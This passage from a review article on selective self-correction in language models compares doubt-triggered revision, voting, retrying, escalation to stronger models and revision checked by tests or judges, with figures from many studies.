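| Corr2Cause | 25 | 5 | 7 | 13 | 0.0 | 3% |

This comparison is slightly unfair to the gates, because an operator would not know in advance which ungated policy would score higher. But the typical gate made almost no difference to accuracy. On GSM8K, four of the five gates that beat both ungated policies did so by a single question. The BoolQ gates did better and cut the revision text by more than half. A random gate's expected accuracy lies between those of the two ungated policies, so beating both is evidence that a gate does better than random selection.

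An operator might instead use labelled questions to choose one of the three policies for each model and benchmark. In 10 of the 82 cases Zhang reports, the chosen policy did worse than keeping the first answers.

Much simpler gates sometimes did about as well as the trained ones. On BoolQ, a threshold on a single measure of either confidence or answer format improved on the first answers by a median of 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the full gate. The simple and full gates covered different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some gates may mainly detect responses with formatting problems.

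All of these results are exploratory. The latest version of Zhang's training program uses training questions to choose a threshold and tests it on separate ones. Earlier versions searched for the best threshold on the validation questions they were given, and the surviving records do not show which version produced each result. If a gate's threshold was tuned on the same questions used to test it, the gate's score is too high.

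The records also list three gates as revising every answer, but those gates' scores differ from the scores for always revising. The listed revision rates and the scores can't both be right if they describe the same run.

### A test of 25 model-task pairs

Chen and colleagues used a stricter procedure. For each of 25 model-task pairs, they tuned a threshold on half of the questions and kept the labels for the other half encrypted until they had fixed the threshold. In a separate exploratory analysis, they used only questions with two readable answers and chose the best of five doubt signals for each model-task pair.

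That analysis measured how much selection could improve accuracy. The "possible gain" in the next table is the number of points that a perfect choice between each first answer and its revision would add to the better of two policies, revising all answers or revising none. The minimum AUROC is the lowest at which selection could raise accuracy by one point over never revising.

| | Possible gain (points) | Best signal's AUROC | Minimum AUROC |
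|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, ARC | 4.2 | 0.646 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.676 | out of reach |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 5.5 | 0.517 | 0.779 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, ARC | 0.4 | 0.788 | out of reach |
| Qwen3.5-2B, GSM8K | 2.5 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MMLU | 1.3 | 0.635 | out of reach |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TriviaQA | 2.6 | 0.767 | 0.710 |

All six pairs with small models failed. Chen and colleagues say these models had answers worth changing but signals too weak to find them. That fits four of the pairs, including the 0.8B model on MMLU, whose best signal was barely better than guessing. In the other two, even perfect selection would have gained less than half a point.

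In the 19 pairs with larger models (4 to 12 billion parameters), by contrast, the signals were often good enough to be useful, but the possible gain was small. It was zero in 13 pairs and above one point in only two. Even allowing for sampling error, it was unlikely to exceed 3.6 points in any pair.

For the larger models, revising only doubtful answers had little room to improve on revising all of them, because these models rarely changed a readable answer and some made only helpful changes. When the 9B model revised its programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, it fixed about four and broke none. Revising only the doubtful programs could not have done better and might have missed some of those repairs.

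The 9B model on TriviaQA was the only model-dataset pair with both a usable signal and something to gain. On the held-out questions, the best possible threshold gained 2.0 points, but finding it required the held-out labels. The policy Chen and colleagues had fixed in advance used a different signal and beat the better of revising every answer or none by 0.5 points, or one question in 200. It was not significantly better than a random gate that revised equally often. They treat this pair as a lead for further research, not as evidence that gating works.

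These results cover one revision procedure and mostly one family of models. A better revision step might give a gate more to select from.

### Revising individual facts

A long answer can contain both right and wrong facts, so a single confidence score may be too crude. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents ConFix, a method that revises only the doubtful facts within a response.

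ConFix splits the response into separate facts, measures the model's confidence in each, and treats those with below-average confidence as doubtful. If four facts have confidences of 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, the average is 85% and only the last fact is doubtful. Because the cut-off is relative, ConFix will usually flag at least one fact even when the whole response is correct.

The model next identifies the details in the doubtful fact that could be wrong, such as a name or date. It then either corrects those details, using the facts it is more confident about as a reference, or reports that there is no error. ConFix accepts a correction only if it raises the model's confidence in the fact. Otherwise, it tries again, and it leaves the fact unchanged if no correction is accepted within a fixed number of attempts.

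Yuan and colleagues measured how many wrong facts each model detected, and had GPT-4 compare the revised facts with the originals.

| | Wrong facts detected (%) | Revisions | Improved (%) | Same (%) | Worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7 | 108 | 46.3 | 24.1 | 29.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.2 | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 8.5 | 83 | 49.4 | 28.9 | 21.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 13.4 | 207 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 80.7 |
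| Llama-2-13B | 30.6 | 418 | 53.4 | 19.6 | 27.1 |

Three models improved about half of the facts they revised and made between a fifth and a third of them worse. But they missed most of their errors, so the overall benefit to a response is probably small. With Llama-2-7B, four out of five revisions made the fact worse. ConFix accepts a revision only when the model's confidence rises, so it doesn't filter out new errors that the model is confident in.

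Yuan and colleagues attribute the Llama-2-7B result to poor calibration, but that seems unlikely to be the full explanation. On one of their two calibration datasets, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.26, compared with 0.24 for Llama-2-13B, which did far better. The evaluation also covers only the facts that ConFix revised, so it does not show whether choosing them by confidence was better than choosing at random.

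### Stronger checks and corrections

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced stated confidence with a more demanding check, in which the model works backwards from its answer. Suppose Keith has 20 books, Jason has 21, and the question is how many they have together. If the model answers 41, the system hides the 20, adds the answer to the question and asks the model for the missing number. If the model gets 20, the system keeps 41. Otherwise, it asks the original question again with a hint that the answer is probably not 41, and checks the new answer the same way.

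With GPT-3.5, this check-and-retry method raised accuracy from 51.3% to 65.2% on AQuA, a set of algebra questions, and from 72.9% to 75.5% on CommonsenseQA. Prompting the model to find mistakes lowered accuracy on both. The check gives the model a specific problem to solve instead of asking for a general opinion of its answer. However, the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the check and how much from the extra attempts. A useful control would retry randomly chosen answers with the same hint.

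Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. Their method, UPTURN, corrects long mathematical solutions. A small trained gate estimates the chance that a solution is right, and the system intervenes if this is below 40% or if it can't find an answer. Another trained component then picks a paragraph break in the solution. The system replaces everything after that break with a new user message, "Resolve this concisely", and the model continues from there.

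Where the solution is cut matters because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In a small test on failed solutions, the model often reached the right answer when it restarted from an early point but rarely from a late one. The form of the instruction also mattered, since the same words made little difference when Jeon and colleagues inserted them into the model's own reasoning instead of a new message.

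Across four reasoning models and six mathematics benchmarks, UPTURN raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 55.3%. Jeon and colleagues trained the gate on 2,874 labelled solutions and used it unchanged with every model.

The UPTURN evaluation compared 16 solutions per question, each corrected at most once, with 32 uncorrected solutions. Generating more solutions does not raise their average accuracy, so the larger number does not make this a meaningful equal-compute comparison of average accuracy. It does raise the chance that at least one solution is right, and UPTURN did better on that measure too. For Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of questions with at least one right solution rose from 43.3% to 70.0%.

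This comparison still doesn't show how much the gate contributes, because it leaves out correcting every solution. Some of the gain may also come from solutions that ran out of space, since the gate always flags those without a readable answer and the new message includes an instruction to be concise.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Revising only doubtful answers can beat both revising all and revising none only if revision fixes some answers and damages others. If revision damages no answers, revising all of them is at least as good, and if it fixes none, leaving them all alone is best. The larger models in Chen and colleagues' test mostly didn't meet this condition, and where they didn't, the quality of the doubt signal couldn't matter.

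Zhang's scores only partly fit this explanation. Gates beat both revising every answer and revising none in 21 of the 38 cases where revising every answer lowered accuracy, but in only 8 of the 35 where it raised accuracy. However, 16 of those 21 successes were on BoolQ. On the other two benchmarks, gates beat both alternatives in 5 of the 19 cases where revising every answer lowered accuracy and 5 of the 29 where it raised accuracy.

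BoolQ may suit gates because changing a wrong yes/no answer always corrects it, so the gate only has to find errors that the model will change. On open questions, the new answer can also be wrong, and Kumaran and colleagues found that ordinary doubt signals could not predict which changes would succeed. Corr2Cause also has two answers, but its gates had less to select from because eight of the 26 models started within a point of 84.77%, the likely score for always answering "no".

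UPTURN also benefited from a low starting accuracy, 37.1% on average. With the same repair and damage rates, a gate for a model at 90% accuracy would need a ratio of hits to false alarms about 15 times as high to break even. Much of UPTURN's success may therefore come from using a strong correction step on questions the models usually got wrong, where even a mediocre gate could have helped.

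## Is a fresh attempt better than a revision?

When a system flags an answer as doubtful, it can ask the model the question again without showing it the first answer, instead of requesting a revision. If it asks several times, it can take a vote among the answers. It can also let the model reason for longer or pass the question to a stronger model.

A fresh attempt avoids anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already given. A model generates text that fits everything in its prompt, so a first answer of "1913" can make the second more likely to be 1913 too. Huang and colleagues argue that any feedback in the prompt also affects the answer, because the model responds to the question and feedback together. In a fresh attempt, the model is given only the question, but this means it can't reuse any sound work from its first attempt.

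### Voting

Self-consistency is the standard way to use several fresh attempts. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its word choice, and the system returns the most common final answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the attempts are independent.

| Chance that one attempt is right | Vote of 3 | Vote of 15 | Vote of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 79% | 98% |
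| 40% | 35% | 21% | 2% |

Voting raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, accuracy would be 50% whether the model answered once or voted over 101 attempts.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) explains that voting estimates the model's single most likely answer, so on open questions the right answer can win without a majority. If the model gives 1927 in 35% of its attempts at the Canberra question and no wrong year in more than 25%, a large vote will almost always return 1927. But if it gives the wrong year 1913 in 45% of its attempts, the vote will return 1913.

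Stronger models gain less from voting. In Mirzaei's experiments on GSM8K, voting over 16 attempts instead of using one raised accuracy from 70.1% to 80.9% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 90.1% to 93.4% for one with 7 billion.

### Sampling more only when answers disagree

Adaptive sampling uses disagreement as the doubt signal and another attempt as the action. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the stopping rule of one such method, Adaptive-Consistency. If the two most common answers have v₁ and v₂ votes, the rule estimates the chance that the leader would stay ahead with unlimited further sampling:

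P(θ > 0.5), where θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution

Here θ is the leader's true share of the votes, and sampling stops when the probability passes a chosen threshold. With a 95% threshold, sampling stops if the first four answers match, because the probability is then 97%. If one of the four differs, the probability is only 81%, and the leader needs six votes to one before sampling stops.

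*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples, with accuracy down by less than 0.1%. In *CGES*, Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025) also used the model's confidence to decide when to stop sampling. Across five reasoning benchmarks, they cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of ordinary self-consistency.

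These rules save computation but don't make the vote more accurate. They also stop soonest on errors that the model repeats every time.

### Choosing among several attempts

A system could ask the model to pick its best attempt instead of taking a majority vote. Mirzaei tested both methods on the same eight solutions to each problem. On competition maths, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 17.3 points lower with picking than with voting. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gap was at most 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap was smaller mainly because the larger model picked the majority answer more often. When its pick differed from the majority answer and exactly one of the two was right, the pick was right in at most a third of cases.

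*Can Uncertainty Metrics Guide Search?* (2025) tested six uncertainty measures as ways to choose among answers. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 150 questions from each of four benchmarks. Choosing the answer with the lowest measured uncertainty generally beat choosing at random but did worse than a majority vote.

The uncertainty signals were more useful for choosing which answers to revise. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, revising only the most doubtful answer to each question raised accuracy nearly as much as revising the majority answer, with fewer revisions. On mathematics and trivia questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy, while revising only the most doubtful ones raised it slightly. But that gain was measured on 150 questions and could be chance, and the entropy signals required 32 samples per question, which is enough for a large majority vote.

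### Retrying uncertain answers once

Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Inference*, reports a 23-point gain from a single selective retry. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The gate used the probabilities that the model gave to the ten answer letters. It triggered a retry if their entropy was above 0.8 or the highest probability was below 0.6. (Entropy here ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 2.3, when all ten are equally likely.)

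The retry is part revision, part fresh attempt. The prompt includes the model's first response, a note that it was uncertain, and an instruction to discard the answer and solve the problem again from first principles.

| | Accuracy (%) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| First answers only | 60.72 | 12,032 |
| Retry uncertain answers | 84.03 | 19,379 |
| Retry every answer | 84.35 | 24,064 |

The gate selected 61% of the questions for a retry, which corrected 2,912 of 4,216 wrong answers (69%) and made 107 of 3,131 right ones wrong (3.4%). Retrying the same share of questions at random would have gained only about 14 points, so the doubt signal clearly helped. Retrying every answer was slightly more accurate than using the gate, but the gate needed 19% fewer calls.

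Much of the gain may come from unusually poor first answers. DeepSeek initially got 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions right, then 75% and 66% after the retry. Guessing would get 10%, and Llama-3-70B, an older and much smaller model, scored 57% and 40% in the benchmark's published results. History and law make up 12% of the questions but account for 28% of the net gain. Unfinished or unreadable first answers could explain these large gains, as they explained many of the gains that Chen and colleagues examined.

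Sun also tested whether the wording of the retry prompt alone produced the gain. The model answered each question only once, with a prompt saying that its last output had high entropy and that it should start again and think step by step. Accuracy was lower than with the ordinary first prompt, and Sun concludes that the gain depends on a real first attempt. However, the prompt referred to an output that didn't exist, which may have confused the model. A better control would be a second attempt without the first response in the prompt. Without that control, we can't tell whether the model benefited from seeing its earlier work or just from trying again.

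The method improved accuracy much less for models with better first answers. A reasoning version of DeepSeek improved from 76.0% to 78.7% after retrying 21% of the questions. Two Qwen3 models retried 57.5% and 65.2% of the questions and gained 0.9 and 1.1 points. On the original MMLU, where accuracy was already 91.13%, the gain was 0.05 points.

The paper's description of the gate also has problems. For right answers, the average entropy equals the average negative logarithm of the right option's probability to six decimal places. This suggests that Sun calculated "entropy" from the highest probability alone, in which case the gate had only one signal. The stated thresholds don't match the 61% retry rate either. When Sun tried 16 pairs of thresholds, every pair with a probability threshold of 0.6 triggered retries on 76% of the questions. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across all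 16 pairs, so the mistake probably has little effect on the main result.

### Interrupting doubtful reasoning

A system can also respond to low confidence before the model finishes its answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) presents DeepConf, which averages the model's confidence over a moving window of recent tokens and abandons an attempt if this average falls too low. DeepConf then takes a vote among the completed attempts, weighted by confidence. It stops sampling when the vote is one-sided enough or the budget runs out.

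*Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the same kind of signal to trigger a correction. For each problem, the model first completes several warm-up attempts without interruption. The system records the lowest confidence in each attempt and sets the trigger threshold at the 10th percentile of these values. With 16 warm-up attempts, that is the second-lowest value.

When a later attempt falls below the threshold, the system pauses it. In a new prompt, the system gives the model the problem and its unfinished reasoning and asks it to criticise and correct that reasoning. The system then adds the correction to the unfinished attempt, and the model continues from there.

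The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, with 32 attempts per problem, including the warm-up. The restart method deletes the text back to the last sentence and has the model continue without a new instruction.

| When confidence is low | Problems solved | Interrupted attempts that end up right | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue (self-consistency) | 21 | – | 16.7 |
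| Discard (DeepConf) | 22 | – | 15.6 |
| Restart | 23 | 35.4% | 16.5 |
| Reflect | 25 | 65.8% | 18.0 |

Reflection solved three more problems than discarding weak attempts did, but used 15% more tokens. With only two attempts per problem, reflection solved 24 and discarding solved 21.

These are small differences on 30 problems. The threshold should interrupt only about two of the 16 later attempts at each problem, and changing two votes out of 32 affects the result only when the vote is close. Zeng and colleagues also don't report how many low-confidence attempts would have reached the right answer without interruption, so the 65.8% has no proper baseline. The restart also keeps nearly all of the doubtful reasoning, so it is not a fresh attempt.

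### Retry and revision at equal compute

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers, with self-consistency, which takes a vote among independent responses. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, using nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% and self-consistency scored 88.2%. Debate had seemed better because earlier work compared it with a vote among only three responses, which scored 82.5%.

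Mirzaei made a more careful comparison with Self-Refine, using three rounds of criticism and rewriting. The last column shows the accuracy of a vote using as many generated tokens as Self-Refine.

| Accuracy (%) | One attempt | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
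| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six cases, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single attempt, although it generated about five or six times as many tokens. Revision did little net harm, but voting with the same number of tokens would have been more accurate. The study compared voting with Self-Refine, debate and other methods in 36 tests, and none of these methods was reliably better than voting in any test. Voting was reliably better in ten, but only two of those differences remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests.

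A system can also combine revision with fresh attempts. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model revises a solution until a revision reproduces it word for word. Revising again would then change nothing, so the system starts a new solution. It chooses the final answer by vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, 49% of first revisions changed nothing.

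At equal compute, this method matched ordinary voting on three of five maths benchmarks and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Across models and benchmarks, the result depended on the net repair rate, which is the share of revisions that fixed a wrong answer minus the share that spoiled a right one. The combined method beat voting by 1.3 points on average when this rate was above 0.25%, but lost by 8.7 points when it was negative.

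On a sample of MATH-500, the combined method took a median of 78.5 seconds per question, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting. But the voting system generated its attempts in four queues. With enough hardware, it could generate them all at once, which isn't possible with successive revisions.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite result. Across five models, making attempts in sequence, each building on the one before, outperformed a vote among independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons. With Qwen3-235B on the 2025 AIME, six sequential attempts scored 76.7%, while a vote among six independent ones scored 30.0%.

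However, each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment on the same problems, a smaller Qwen3 model used about 17,000 tokens per attempt. Many of the independent attempts therefore probably reached the limit before producing an answer, so they did not count in the vote. In a sequence, the model could continue its unfinished reasoning in the next step. The median advantage of the sequence was 17 points on the AIME problems but only 2.5 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that may need fewer tokens. The study is therefore better evidence for letting a model finish its reasoning than for revising a finished answer.

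Repeated revision has also done well in competitive programming, where a system can't choose an answer by counting matches. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 0.49 with repeated checking and refinement and about 0.45 with parallel attempts, both at 160,000 tokens per problem. Running several refinement sequences in parallel worked best.

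The choice between a fresh attempt and a revision may matter little for accuracy when a strong model can use many tokens. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash used 442,000 tokens on each 2024 AIME problem. Repeated refinement scored 90.4%, and a method that wrote several drafts in parallel, summarised them and then refined the result scored 90.6%.

### Passing the question to a stronger model

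Every fresh attempt draws on the same knowledge as the first, so it can't supply a date that the model never learned. A stronger model may know the date, so escalating to one can add new information without a search. This matters most for errors that the first model makes every time, because voting can't correct them. Samples agree on these errors, so the decision to escalate needs a signal other than agreement to catch them. Escalation won't help if both models learned the same mistake.

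*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared cheap models given extra computation with a single attempt by Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows results for the best cheap model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 competition maths problems. Costs cover every model call and use DeepSeek's peak prices.

| | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
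| Flash, one attempt | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, criticise and revise | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote among three attempts | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, pick the best of three attempts | 52 | $0.176 |
| Opus, one attempt | 57 | $0.103 |

At these prices, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than multiple attempts by Flash. DeepSeek's off-peak prices are about half as high. At those prices, a vote among three Flash attempts would cost $0.072 and still solve seven fewer problems than Opus.

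Yang and colleagues did not test a gate that escalates only doubtful answers, but their figures allow a rough estimate. A perfect gate would send Opus the 14 problems that Flash got wrong. Opus failed on only three problems in total, so the two models together would solve at least 57, at an average cost of about $0.075. A gate that escalated more than half of the problems would cost more than sending every problem straight to Opus. The break-even point is probably lower, because the escalated problems are likely to be harder and need longer answers.

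The gap was wider on 160 tasks that involved operating apps. Opus completed 148, while Flash completed 78 in one attempt and at most 82 with extra computation. But on 100 programming problems, Flash solved 99 for $0.013 each and Opus solved 93 for $0.028. Opus also solved 99 after Yang and colleagues supplied a missing software library. Escalating programming problems from Flash to Opus would have cost more and solved at most one more problem.

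## Does an outside check make revision reliable?

Suppose a model writes a function to find the median of a list, and the function returns 3 instead of 4 for the list 1, 3, 5, 7. A test on that list shows that the function is wrong, however confident the model was in it. A correct function never fails a correct test, so false alarms are rare. The failed test also identifies an input that the function handles wrongly, which helps locate the fault. After a revision, the system can run the test again and keep the new function only if it passes.

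A calculator can show that a sum is wrong and supply the right value. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof and reports where it fails. If it accepts the proof, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement does not match the original question. Unit tests, which run a program on selected inputs, give a weaker guarantee. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that they are less comprehensive than proof checkers and can accept wrong programs or reject right ones.

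In the earlier example, revision corrected 30% of wrong answers and made 10% of right answers wrong. The next table uses the same rates and adds a test that flags 95% of wrong answers and 1% of right ones.

| Gate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Gain at 80% accuracy (points) | Gain at 95% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt signal | 60% | 15% | +2.4 | −0.5 |
| Test | 95% | 1% | +5.6 | +1.3 |
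| Perfect gate | 100% | 0% | +6.0 | +1.5 |

The test is nearly as good as a perfect gate, even for the stronger model. But one revision leaves 70% of the flagged errors uncorrected. To repair more of them, the system has to keep trying until an answer passes the test.

### Doubt against tests in code generation

In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) compared correction guided by uncertainty with correction guided by tests. They ran three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters on 31 problems from HumanEval and 155 from BigCodeBench, a harder set based on real software libraries.

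They first measured how closely five signals tracked correctness on HumanEval. Four were doubt signals in the usual sense: the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions, its stated confidence, the entropy across differently worded prompts, and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy. Their correlations with correctness ranged from −0.63 to 0.02. (A useful measure of uncertainty should have a strongly negative correlation.)

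The fifth signal, called P(True), did much better on two of the models, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.78, and reached 0.30 on the third. But P(True) here is the share of several sampled programs that pass the unit tests, so it already includes the result of an outside check. The same kind of test also defines correctness.

For the correction experiments, they chose the probe because it costs almost nothing to run, and tested three policies:

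- **Adaptive decoding.** The probe reads the model's activations before it writes the program. If doubt is high, the system uses a slower method of choosing tokens.
- **Regeneration guided by doubt.** The model writes a whole program. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the model writes new ones until the score falls, with a limit of five attempts.
- **Regeneration guided by tests.** The model writes new programs until one passes all the tests, with the same limit.

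| Accuracy (%) | First program | Adaptive decoding | Guided by doubt | Guided by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 39 | 42 | 29 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 81 | 77 | 77 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 61 | 55 | 58 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | 27.1 | 25.2 | 23.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18.1 | 18.7 | 23.9 | 38.1 |

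Regeneration guided by uncertainty lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, and adaptive decoding lowered it in four. The conference abstract by Lalwani, Rakasi and colleagues reports these counts as 11 of 12 and 10 of 12, but the full paper's tables contain only six comparisons for each policy. Some of the losses are also tiny, since a 3-point drop on HumanEval is one problem out of 31.

Rakasi and colleagues think the doubt-guided policy failed because it replaced correct programs with worse ones. The first program used the model's most likely token at each step, while the replacements were random samples. Resampling on doubt may work better in other settings. In *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, Almeida, Dasari and colleagues report gains of up to 15.6 points with much larger models that could also run code as they worked.

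Regeneration guided by tests raised scores by 6 to 26 points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. However, the paper describes no separate tests for scoring the final programs. If the same tests guided regeneration and scored the results, regeneration could not make a right program wrong, because any program that passed would count as right. The result would resemble Huang and colleagues' experiment with answer labels, and the gains would measure how often a model writes at least one passing program given several more tries.

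That is still useful to a programmer who has thorough tests before the code exists. With incomplete tests, some of the passing programs would be wrong, and the true gain would be smaller.

### Does the model need to see what failed?

Rakasi and colleagues' published regeneration prompt gives the model only a notice that its previous attempt failed and an instruction to try a different approach. Other methods supply more detail. Self-debugging, introduced in 2023, gives the model test results and execution traces from its program. CRITIC, from the same year, has the model check its answer with tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter and revise it using the results.

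In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) points out that studies of such methods often change several things at once. The model sees its failed program, sees the test output and gets another attempt, so a gain could come from any of these.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared retrying from scratch with revising a failed program on 378 short Python problems. Whenever a program failed, Qwen2.5-Coder tried again, up to eight times. In one condition, it saw only the original problem. In the other three, it saw its failed program alone, with the test output, or with the test output and an instruction to diagnose the fault first.

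| Problems solved (%) | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program | Program and test output | Program, output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Retrying with test output seems to help the smallest model, which scored 12.2 points higher than with a single attempt. But fresh attempts raised its score by 18.3 points and used half as many tokens. For the 7B model, the differences between the four kinds of retry were too small to distinguish from chance.

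The reason seems to be anchoring. Models that saw their failed program wrote an almost identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The harm was greatest for models with the weakest first programs. In all four conditions, though, the test determined when to stop, and this alone made repeated attempts valuable.

Verma used the same tests for feedback and scoring, which should have favoured the conditions with test output. İşcan avoided this by scoring programs with additional hidden tests. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters made four more attempts in each of 290 cases where eight earlier programs had all failed. The models solved 26 cases when they started again, 8 when they saw only a failed program, and 26 when they also saw its test output. The test output made up for the harm of showing the failed program, but gave no measured advantage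 over starting again.

Studies that compare feedback with a single attempt can't separate these effects. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), for example, Llama 3.2 3B's score on HumanEval rose from 46.7% to 57.3% when it revised its programs using execution results.

Checks may help larger models more when the checks cover exactly what the task requires. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a system that learns small Python functions for checking answers, which GPT-4.1 could then use as tools. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. A program can easily check many such instructions. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

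### Strong coding agents that test their own work

With stronger models, running code can add little. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, fix 200 reported bugs in real software projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In another, the prompt included an instruction not to run tests, and the software that the projects depend on was missing.

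Across both agents, 274 of 400 attempts succeeded without running code and 279 succeeded with it. Running code turned 21 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the difference of 1.25 points could easily be chance. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it could not run tests. The samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from running code. In a stricter version that blocked test commands, Claude Code fixed 63 of 100 bugs, compared with 67 when it could run them.

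The agents' choice of tests helps to explain this. Among the failed repairs that an agent had tested, 81% of Claude Code's and all of Codex's had passed at least one of the agent's chosen tests but then failed the official ones. An agent that misunderstands a bug may choose a test that reflects the same misunderstanding. Although the test result is outside evidence, what it shows depends on the agent's judgment in choosing the test.

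### When a wrong answer passes

A second model can check answers that no program can test, but its errors may overlap with the first model's. In Kim, in *SIEVE*| 

the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model than those it checked. It accepted up to 89.5% of wrong answers from Gemma models on school maths problems. Depending on which model it was checking, it also rejected between 0% and 14.4% of right answers. A judge that accepts 89.5% of wrong answers has a hit rate of only 10.5%. In the example at 80% accuracy, revision would then lose accuracy if the judge rejected more than 7.9% of right answers.

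Even a strict check becomes less reliable when a system keeps trying until an answer passes. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. The model again gets 800 of 1,000 questions right at first. On 100 of the other questions, each new attempt has a 30% chance of being right, and on the remaining 100 the model never succeeds. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the expected results are:

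| Retries allowed | Right | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 10 | 190 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 829 | 18 | 153 | 97.9% |
| 5 | 874 | 40 | 86 | 95.6% |
| 20 | 885 | 81 | 34 | 91.6% |
| 100 | 885 | 114 | 1 | 88.6% |

Going from 5 to 20 retries adds 11 right answers and 41 wrong ones. After that, almost every newly accepted answer is wrong, because the only questions left are ones the model can't answer. 100 retries are worse than none if an accepted wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good and a rejected answer counts as zero.

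*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a formula for the limit on a single question. If the system retries until an answer passes, the chance that the accepted answer is right is:

p·T / (p·T + (1 − p)·F)

If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has a 90% chance of being right when each attempt has a 30% chance of being right. That 90% falls to 51% when each attempt has a 5% chance, and to 17% when each has a 1% chance.

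Real checks show the same pattern. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) simulated repeated attempts at programming problems, with a penalty for wrong programs that passed the tests (false passes). The benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could become negative, because the easy problems were solved early, leaving the hard ones, where false passes were more common. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-examined accepted answers and found more false passes among problems that had taken more attempts.

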